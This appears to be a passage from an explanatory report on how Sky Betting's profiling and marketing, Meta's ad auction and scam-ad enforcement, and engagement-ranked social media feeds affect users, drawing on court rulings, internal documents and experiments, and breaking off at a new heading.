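Sky held around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer at any one time, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Its marketing team used models of how customers were likely to behave, and fed customers' responses to marketing back into the system. This was profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's behaviour or traits. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reported that RTM, a customer who lost £46,000, obtained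 more than 2,400 spreadsheets of data through requests to Sky and the legal proceedings. Sky classed him as a "high-value" customer and wanted to win him back when he stopped playing. It sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, and he often deposited money as a direct result.

Sky also had a system for stopping marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never identified RTM as one of them. The judge found that he had too little money to set off the system's financial triggers, even when he was spending all he could get. As Computer Weekly reported, Sky's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk.

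RTM's agreement to all this came in three steps, which the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) sets out:

- In April 2017 he activated his account and clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, small files that let a website track its visitors. He received no direct marketing at first.
- In July 2017 Sky recorded that he had opted in to marketing, and began sending it two days later. He did not remember opting in, and the trial judge could not establish exactly what he had done.
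- In April 2018, according to Sky's records, he ticked boxes confirming that he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice, then kept his existing marketing preferences. He told the court that he had not read the notice.

Refusing cookies would probably not have prevented the emails. Sky used cookie data to personalise advertisements on other websites, but it built the profiles it used for direct marketing mainly from customers' transactions.

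### Can a compulsive gambler consent to gambling offers?

UK data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that RTM's consent fell short of this standard. She looked at what he had understood and wanted, how freely he had made his choices, and what evidence Sky had of his consent. She found that his gambling problem had impaired his decisions and that he had agreed to the marketing to get on with gambling. She therefore concluded that Sky's use of cookies for this marketing, its profiling and the marketing itself had been unlawful.

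The judge's ruling concerned one man's consent, and she described the balance in his case as possibly a fine one. She did not ban operators from marketing to problem gamblers in general. She left compensation for later, so she did not work out how much of his losses the marketing had caused.

Sky appealed, and in April 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. Lord Justice Warby held that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the signal met the four legal requirements. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking or that they had no gambling problem.

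The court gave practical as well as linguistic reasons. No consent form can show whether a customer agreed because of an addiction the company doesn't know about, so under the High Court's test even careful companies would have broken the law. The same problem would arise with alcohol sales, or with a customer whom somebody else was secretly coercing. The court also found that Sky had not had a fair chance to respond to the three-part test, which the trial judge had devised herself.

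Sky and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had proposed as a compromise that consent could be invalid if the company knew, or should have known, about the customer's problem. The court rejected this too, but suggested that using someone's data in those circumstances might still be unfair, which would break a separate rule. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advised organisations to watch this argument. It would shift attention from the customer's consent to what the operator could have learned from its own data.

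The two courts disagreed partly about what a choice can show. The trial judge accepted that RTM "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". A system that infers people's interests from their choices would treat that craving, and every deposit that followed, as evidence that the emails were good for him. The appeal court decided only that the law of consent should not depend on a person's state of mind, and that filling gaps in the protection of problem gamblers was a job for Parliament. It did not endorse inferring RTM's interests from his choices.

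On 28 September 2026, RTM received permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court on some of his grounds (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). He had asked the court to decide whether consent has a subjective element, and had raised two procedural questions. As of late 2026, the appeal is pending and the objective test stands. The Court of Appeal also sent the case back to the High Court, and RTM's claims that Sky used his data unfairly and broke other data protection rules remain undecided.

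### How much marketing changes betting

RTM's deposits after receiving emails do not show how much he would have gambled without them. Operators send more offers to people they expect to respond, so heavy gamblers would receive more marketing even if it had no effect on their gambling. A fair comparison requires similar people, some of whom stop receiving the emails for reasons unrelated to their gambling.

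In a trial reported in 2025, researchers at Central Queensland University and the University of Bristol randomly assigned just over 200 Australian sports and race bettors either to opt out of direct marketing or to keep receiving it. Those who opted out placed about 23% fewer bets, spent about 39% less and reported about two-thirds fewer short-term harms from gambling.

These effects are large for such a simple change, but they may be exaggerated because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own behaviour. The trial was also too small and short to estimate the long-term effect precisely. It is still better evidence than a record of who opened an email and then placed a bet, and the fall in reported harm makes it harder to argue that the messages merely informed people of offers they were glad to have.

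### How well operators can detect harm

Researchers test harm-detection models by comparing the models' scores with customers' answers to a questionnaire on gambling problems. In Quebec, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) did this with about 9,000 customers of the province's state-run gambling website. Given one customer with a gambling problem and one without, their best models gave the first a higher score more than 80% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the models still make many errors when most customers have no problem.

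Suppose 40 of an operator's 1,000 customers have a gambling problem. A model of roughly this quality could identify 30 of them if the operator accepted false alarms for a quarter of the other 960. It would flag 270 people, 240 of whom had no problem, and miss ten who did.

Whether 240 false alarms are too many depends on what the operator does with the flagged accounts. Closing all 270 would be a serious intrusion on the 240 people who gamble safely. If the operator only stopped sending bonuses to those accounts, these people would lose little and could still bet whenever they wanted. The operator might lose much more, because the model would tend to flag its heaviest gamblers. A profit-seeking operator therefore has a reason to set a high threshold even for mild precautions.

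### The industry's case and its record

The industry can fairly say that most of its customers gamble without serious harm, and that stopping all personalised offers would be a loss to people who enjoy them. It has also long argued, as the New Statesman reported, that tracking lets online operators notice a problem as it emerges and act on it. A betting shop that takes cash from strangers has much less information about its customers. Online operators could learn still more by sharing data, since someone who loses a modest amount with each of five companies may look safe to all of them. The ICO has examined how they could do this, and said in its report that data protection law should not be considered a barrier.

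However, Sky had ample data on RTM and still set the thresholds for its safeguards too high to protect him. Operators have also marketed to people who had formally excluded themselves from gambling, whom they could identify without a predictive model. Decision Marketing's *ICO probes Sky Bet as odds lower on sector data abuse* reports that Sky paid a £1 million fine in 2018 for sending tens of thousands of marketing messages to such people. The Guardian reported that the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator in Great Britain, fined Paddy Power £490,000 in 2023 for a similar failure.

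None of this proves that operators deliberately seek out addicts. The ICO reprimanded Sky in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. However, a model built to identify valuable customers can select vulnerable gamblers without anyone intending it. Flutter, which bought Sky in 2020, says it has made "significant changes" since RTM was a customer.

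Since May 2025 the Commission has required online operators to let customers choose which products they want to hear about, such as betting or casino games, and by which channels, such as email or text. The default must be no marketing. Operators therefore cannot treat agreement to football offers as agreement to casino promotions, but a person with a gambling problem can still opt in to everything.

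Other rules depend less on the customer's choice. Since February 2025, operators have had to check for signs of financial vulnerability when a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in 30 days. The limit is low enough to cover many people of modest means, but the check relies on public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments for debt. Someone who gambles away all their wages without defaulting on a debt could pass it. Operators must also stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. But each operator defines those indicators itself, so one could still use a threshold as unrealistic as the one in RTM's case unless the Commission challenges it.

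Customers harmed when an operator fails to follow such rules may struggle to win compensation. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim against Betfair by the widow of Luke Ashton, a customer who had died by suicide. She argued that the company had failed to identify and respond to his gambling. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care. In *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026), Bethan Lloyd, a partner at Wiggin, the law firm that represented Sky against RTM, says the ruling mainly narrows when a court can treat an operator as having known about a customer's disorder.

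Parliament could impose stricter duties, but the government has shown little interest in a broad ban on advertising. In the same month, it rejected most of a Lords committee's proposals but agreed to close a legal gap that limits ministers' powers over online gambling advertisements (Bjoerck, 2026, *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban*).

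## Advertising on Facebook: targeting, scam advertisements and an ad-free comparison group

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells other businesses the chance to reach its users, whereas a gambling operator promotes its own bets to its own customers. Meta's advertisers range from local bakeries to criminals posing as celebrities, and it chooses among them each time a user scrolls to an ad slot. Meta gets paid whether or not the buyer likes the product, so the buyer's interests can affect which ads appear only through Meta's ranking system, its rules on who may advertise or its fear of losing users.

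### How the auction ranks ads

Advertisers first choose whom they want to reach. As Instagram explains to its users, they can select people by age, location or interests, upload a list of customers' email addresses, or ask for people who resemble their existing customers. Meta restricts these choices for ads about credit, jobs and housing, and for ads aimed at young people. The ads whose chosen audience includes a particular user then compete in an auction, which depends on three quantities:

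- the bid, which is what the advertiser offers for the action it wants, such as a visit to its website or a purchase;
- the estimated action rate, which is the predicted chance that this user will take that action, based partly on what they have done on and off Meta's apps;
- the quality score, which draws on feedback from people who saw or hid the ad and on signs of low quality, such as sensational language.

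The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality.

Suppose three ads compete for one place in a user's feed, and each advertiser bids for a sale.

| Ad | Bid | Predicted chance of a sale | Bid × chance | Quality adjustment | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 | 2% | $0.40 | +$0.05 | $0.45 |
| Share-trading course | $100 | 0.6% | $0.60 | −$0.20 | $0.40 |
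| Garden furniture | $60 | 0.3% | $0.18 | +$0.05 | $0.23 |

The shoe advertisement wins, although the trading course's advertiser bid five times as much. If Meta had deducted only ten cents for the course's poor quality, the course would have won with 50 cents.

The formula gives users some protection. People who never run will see few ads for running shoes, because their predicted chance of buying is low. An ad that many people hide also loses points. But the signs of quality that Instagram lists come from the ad and from reactions to it, so a well-made ad for a bad product can do well on all of them.

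The auction also rewards high profit margins, even if Meta does not know them. Suppose different sellers offered products A and B from the earlier example, and each seller bid its whole margin. Product B, which leaves its buyers worse off, would start 70 cents ahead, and only the quality adjustment could close the gap. Because the score includes bids based on the sellers' margins, the result is the same as in a shop that ranks products by its own margin.

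### Uplift: predicting influence

An advertiser that pays to reach people who would have bought anyway wastes its money. Uplift is the change in a person's chance of buying that is caused by showing them the message:

uplift = chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it.

Suppose an ad raises Carla's chance of buying from 2% to 8%, and Dev's from 29% to 30%. A model that predicts purchases ranks Dev first, because Dev is far more likely to buy after seeing the ad. An uplift model ranks people by how much the ad raises their chance of buying, so it puts Carla first, with a rise of six percentage points to Dev's one. If a sale earns $10 and showing the ad costs $0.20, advertising to Carla brings in an expected 0.06 × $10 − $0.20 = $0.40, while advertising to Dev loses an expected $0.10.

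A company cannot directly observe an ad's effect on one person (the uplift), because nobody can both see the ad and not see it. It can estimate uplift by withholding the ad from a random group. One common method is to train one model on people who saw the ad and another on people who did not, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's.

Uplift measures how much an ad influences purchases, not whether buyers benefit. With an uplift of six points, showing the ad to 1,000 people like Carla produces about 60 extra sales. At that same uplift, the extra buyers gain $720 in total if the product leaves each of them $12 better off, but lose $180 if it leaves each of them $3 worse off. Carla may respond strongly because she had never heard of a product she needs, or because she is short of money and the ad promises an easy solution.

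The auction that Instagram describes uses the predicted chance that a person will take an action, not how much the ad changes that chance. At the same bid, the ad would therefore score higher in Dev's feed than in Carla's, and the advertiser might credit it with a purchase that Dev was about to make anyway.

### The ad-free comparison group

The best evidence that ads do users little harm comes from a long experiment in which Facebook randomly assigned 0.5% of its users to see no ads in the news feed. When the experiment had been running for nine years, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared how much these users valued Facebook with how much users who saw ads as usual valued it.

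The researchers recruited a representative sample of 53,083 users from the two groups and offered them money to give up Facebook. The offers had real consequences, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would need at least $32 to give up Facebook for a month does best to refuse $25 and accept $40. The answers show the median valuation, which is the amount at which half the users would accept.

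Users who saw ads and users who didn't did not differ significantly in how much they valued Facebook. In the 2024 version of the paper, which had slightly more participants, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a median valuation of $31.95 a month and said they could have detected a difference of $3.18. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that ads reduce Facebook's value to the median user by more than 10%. Smaller losses could still be large in total, since $3 a month for 100 million people is $3.6 billion a year.

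This result may mean that people barely mind the ads, or that the ads annoy people about as much as they help them find things they want. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the net effect.

The study also measures users' interests by their choices about Facebook, not by what happened to them after they clicked on an ad. Collis's slides on the study, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, list purchases made through ads among the effects a full analysis would have to add. Suppose a user buys a $50 blender through an ad and it breaks within a week. She may blame the shop and value Facebook as much as before. Even if she blames Facebook, in the experiment she is valuing the next month on Facebook, and the $50 is already gone. For the same reason, the risk of losing users is a weak deterrent to showing bad ads. Someone who would need $32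 to give up Facebook for a month is unlikely to leave over one disappointing purchase.

Rare but large losses hardly affect a median. If one user in a hundred lost $5,000 to an investment scam, the average loss would be $50 per user, but the median valuation might not change. A sample of Facebook users would also exclude people who had left because of the ads.

The study's design has other limits. A few ads still reached the ad-free group, which would make a difference harder to find. The study compared ads with no ads, so it cannot show whether targeted ads are better or worse for users than untargeted ones. The ad-free group also used a service funded by ads shown to other users. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, describes the industry's argument that restricting targeting would hurt consumers as well as advertisers and make free services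 harder to provide. The experiment does not test that argument, because it does not show what Facebook would offer or charge without advertising revenue.

Four of the seven researchers on the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked at Meta. Meta had an interest in the answer, but it also controlled the comparison group, so outsiders could hardly have done the study without it. The random assignment and large sample make the main finding hard to dismiss. The study also expresses the cost of ads in dollars, whereas Google's tests of showing fewer ads tracked how people's clicking changed.

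### Prices and sellers in targeted ads

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, studied the products in ads that companies target using records of people's online behaviour, and asked whether buyers would have done better without the ads. Participants saw the ads while browsing a range of websites, so the results are not specific to Facebook.

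According to an early draft by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues, participants browsed on their own devices while the researchers recorded the products in the ads they saw. The researchers then found competing products through a search engine, and picked random products from ads other participants had seen to represent ads not targeted to a person's interests. Participants judged all three kinds of product on relevance, novelty, quality and fairness of price, and said how likely they were to buy them.

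Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023), an article from a trade association of online publishers, summarises the participants' reactions. They knew less about the sellers in targeted ads, and thought the products were of lower quality and cost more.

The second of the two experiments, with 493 participants and 2,370 products, also compared actual prices and sellers' ratings. Jiang reports in *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”* that products in targeted ads cost 25% more on average than those in search results. Sellers with an F rating were significantly more common in the ads. People were better off with targeted ads than with random products, but worse off than with search results.

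The right comparison depends on what the person would have done without the ad. Someone who was about to search for a lamp and would have found one for $40 loses $10 by buying a similar one for $50 through an ad. Someone who would never have thought to look for a lamp may be glad of the ad even at the higher price. Supporters of targeting can cite this second case and the finding that targeted ads beat random ones.

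However, much of the apparent benefit came from people like Dev. Participants found targeted products more relevant and were more willing to buy them, mainly because some had already searched for the same product. An ad shown after that search saves them little searching. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* makes a similar objection to using clicks as evidence of benefit. Targeted ads get more clicks, but clicks are weak evidence of the price people paid or the quality of the seller.

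The study does not establish why advertised products cost more. Sellers have to recover the cost of advertising. Those with higher margins can also bid more, so the auction may favour expensive products. Little-known sellers may also advertise because they do not appear near the top of search results. If so, they might charge the same prices without targeting.

These results are compatible with the Facebook experiment. A person who overpaid by $10 four times a year would lose $40, slightly more than the $38 a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could have detected. But their experiment would register that loss only if the buyer noticed it and thought less of Facebook as a result.

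### What Meta's documents showed about scams

Scam ads are more clearly harmful than higher prices, which may be worth paying for convenience. In November 2025, Reuters began publishing articles about scam ads based on internal Meta documents. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

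In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products. Within a narrower category, scam ads with clear signs of deception, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these "higher risk" ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is a little over a tenth of a cent per showing, so Meta's income from showing a scam ad can be tiny compared with what a victim loses.

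Before each auction, Meta's systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if that chance was at least 95%. A high threshold protects honest businesses, which can lose their main source of customers if Meta bans them by mistake. Suppose these estimates were accurate and Meta could only ban an advertiser or leave it alone. With a 95% threshold, Meta would be treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as letting one fraudster continue. It would also ban none of 100 advertisers that each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, although about 90 of them would be fraudsters.

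Meta charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win an auction. These higher charges were called "penalty bids" in the documents. Suppose the next-best ad has a total value of 45 cents, and 1% of people who see the scammer's ad will send money. Leaving quality aside, the scammer has to bid $45 per victim to win. If Meta deducts a penalty of 15 cents from the ad's score, the scammer has to bid $60. A scammer who takes $50 from each victim drops out, but one who takes $500 can stay and pay Meta more.

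In this example, the 15-cent penalty is also far smaller than the harm. If Meta thinks there is an 80% chance that the ad is a scam, the viewer's expected loss is 0.8 × 1% × $500 = $4 each time the ad appears. A penalty of $4 would raise the necessary bid to $445 per victim, leaving the scammer at most $55 of each $500.

Reuters described the financial effect on Meta as mixed, because the company sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the following months showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. A small loss of revenue suggests that Meta did not introduce the penalty simply to make money, even though the higher charges made up for some of the lost sales.

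The documents also said that people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them. This is because a click suggests interest, which raises the estimated action rate the auction uses for similar ads. If a click raised a user's predicted response to the share-trading course above from 0.6% to 1.8%, the course's total value would rise from 40 cents to $1.60, easily beating the running shoes. Like a lender's profit model, the system can find people who make costly mistakes without identifying anyone as gullible.

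Users would find it hard to protect themselves from this. Instagram lets them hide an ad, change their ad preferences and see whom an advertiser wanted to reach. But before sending money, they most need to know how likely Meta thinks it is that the advertiser is a fraudster, and they can't learn that from any of these tools.

### What enforcement would have cost

Meta's enforcement rules gave larger advertisers more leeway. According to one document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. According to another, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards that amount.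 By comparison, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that it thought carried a higher legal risk. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows that stronger enforcement could work. China blocks Meta's platforms, but Chinese companies spend heavily on ads shown to people in other countries. Meta calculated that scams and other banned content made up about 19% of the revenue from these ads, or more than $3 billion a year. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. When staff later found that protected accounts were responsible for most of a batch of banned ads, one asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled those accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact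 is too high". Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

Checking advertisers' identities would be another way to reduce fraud without banning everyone who looks suspicious. An honest business can usually prove who it is, so a check would harm it less than a wrongful ban. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its total revenue by up to 4.8%. According to the documents, Meta decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it.

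Taiwan required verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell by 96%, but verification alone may not explain the fall because the government had also introduced a detection system and a complaints portal.

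Meta also found that its system showed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Advertisers blocked in Taiwan still had money to spend, and the auction still ranked their ads wherever they were allowed. The fall in Taiwan therefore overstates the benefit to users worldwide.

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system by placing ads for a supposed investment that returned 10% a week. He used agencies with access to protected accounts. The ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of inquiries, to which he replied that he was a journalist. Meta's software also offered to improve the ads with AI, and one suggested version began, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The software would have tested the versions on users and spent more on the best performers, but Horwitz declined. His test shows that an advertising tool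 can make a scam more persuasive without detecting that it is a scam, though a handful of ads cannot show how often this happens.

### Meta's reply and the cases of 2026

Meta disputes the overall picture. Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10% projection was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but did not give a new figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

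The documents support part of this defence, as they include plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. But by reducing it gradually, the company accepts that users will lose money in the meantime. The fall in reports is encouraging, although a scam is counted only if the victim recognises and reports it.

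Several groups have taken Meta to court. Section 230, a US law, generally shields online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. The Consumer Federation of America argued in July 2026 that this protection does not cover Meta's conduct (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

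How much Meta helps advertisers matters to this dispute. Three American users who say they lost money to cryptocurrency scams allege that Meta helped to create, place and target the ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. Its Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, alleges that Meta knowingly used people's data to help advertisers reach vulnerable users who were likely to respond. This allegation goes further than the documents Reuters described, which showed that personalisation led to more scam ads for people who had clicked on one. As with Sky's gambling offers, such an effect does not prove intent, so Rhode Island will need evidence of what Meta knew and meant to do.

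Victims may also lose lawsuits for reasons unrelated to Meta's conduct. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

The European Union examines how Meta manages the risk instead of asking who caused a particular loss. Its Digital Services Act limits some personalised advertising and requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to users. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks from scam ads. The Commission had found millions of deceptive ads, which had appeared billions of times in the EU. It also criticised Meta's tools for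 reporting these ads and its efforts to detect fake accounts, and suggested verifying advertisers.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and said that it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year. It can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of over $200 billion. One of the documents Reuters saw mentioned expected penalties of only up to $1 billion. The maximum fine would also exceed the most revenue Meta expected to lose in a year by verifying every advertiser, although Meta would pay the fine once and could lose the revenue every year.

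## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Meta's auction chooses the ads in a feed, and a separate system ranks the posts around them. Those posts earn Meta nothing directly, but they affect how long people stay and so how many ads it can show them. Users give up time rather than money, and because no bill shows the loss, it is easier to overlook than a late fee or a lost bet.

### What the score rewards

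*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, since renamed X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. Other large platforms use the same kind of weighted score as X, but the list of predicted actions varies. The paper cites a 2021 press report that TikTok predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

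Suppose a feed has room for one more post and uses the invented weights below.

| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Long view (weight 2) | Report (weight −50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0.50 |
| A political insult | 5% | 6% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.95 |

The insult ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. The ranking counts a furious reply as much as a friendly one, and few people report posts that annoy them.

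Advertising gives platforms a reason to keep people scrolling. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that most of their revenue depends on getting people to view or click on as many ads as possible. If a platform shows one ad for every five posts and earns a cent from each ad, it makes 20 cents from someone who scrolls through 100 posts and 40 cents from someone who scrolls through 200, whether or not the second person is glad to have stayed longer.

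In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the three platforms and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic. They also moved some of their time to platforms where the extension did not work, so a company that hid toxic posts when its competitors did not might lose business to them. A separate survey experiment found that toxic posts arouse curiosity, which helps explain why people engage with them.

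### When a longer session is worth less

A platform cannot tell from the length of a session whether the user is enjoying it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows why, comparing the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may have eaten the chips without thinking and hope that the host will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad with less worry, because guests are less likely to eat salad without thinking.

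In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time that the impulsive self will waste. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested;
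- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere;
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the posts the user views afterwards, each of which brings no benefit and takes up time worth W.

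Suppose a post is worth 2 to the user, the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere, and q is 0.8. Without the impulsive self, the user views five posts on average and gains 1 from each, so the visit is worth 5. If each post also has a 75% chance of hooking the impulsive self, the user views three more posts on average and loses 1 on each. The visit then lasts eight posts but is worth only 2. The table compares this with other changes to the feed.

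| Feed | v | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Better, and somewhat moreish | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

A platform that records only session length can't distinguish an eight-post visit worth 8 to the user from one worth 2, and if it sells ads it earns the same from both. Raising engagement helps the user when the posts become more valuable or hold the reflective self's interest for longer, but harms the user when the posts mainly become harder to stop viewing. Some moreishness can be worth having if it comes with better posts, as in the last row, where the session is both longer and more valuable.

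If a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. In the example, this happens at ten posts. Any further increase makes a visit worse than not going, so the user's reflective self stops opening the app. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, but it still fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Replacing advertising with subscriptions would therefore not be enough. A platform would also need evidence from outside the session about what users want. It would have to judge features such as autoplay by the posts they serve, since autoplay is fine when users value those posts on reflection.

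The model assumes that only the reflective self's gains count as the user's real interest, and that users can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them. Experiments are needed to determine whether real feeds contain more content that users consume on impulse or more that they value on reflection.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American adults in February 2023 and published the final version of the study in 2025. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts that the person followed. They left out advertisements.

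Each participant then rated the roughly twenty posts in random order, without being told which ranking each came from. For each post, they judged what emotions the author was expressing and reported how they felt themselves and whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the post affected their view of that side.

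The table compares the engagement ranking with the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings usually vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
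| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, users preferred the algorithm's choices by a tiny margin that was unlikely to be due to chance. For political posts, they preferred the chronological selection, and the engagement ranking raised the anger expressed in the posts by 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement-ranked posts made readers feel more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected these posts to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

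Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. If time spent reveals preference, this would show that they liked that ranking better. Users' ratings in the experiment support this only weakly for posts in general and contradict it for political posts. The experiment measures people's interests by their considered preferences about individual posts, so it cannot show whether their lives went better or worse.

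The researchers also built a third ranking from the ten posts that each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. These posts expressed less anger and hostility than those chosen by the engagement ranking and left readers happier. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing posts by the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side barely changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, this ranking greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A platform that ranks posts by users' survey answers could choose from thousands of posts rather than about twenty, so it might do better.

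The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the snapshot could not capture slow effects. For example, if the ranking rewards angrier posts, users may learn to write them. Those posts would then appear in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would miss that part of the ranking's effect.

More recent research on X has had similar results. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers asked 715 users about their values and compared two feeds in each account. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed than posts that fitted them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. The effect may vary between users. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranked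 feed raised left-leaning users' exposure to toxic posts by 80% compared with the chronological feed, but made no detectable difference for right-leaning users.

### Time that people would rather not have spent

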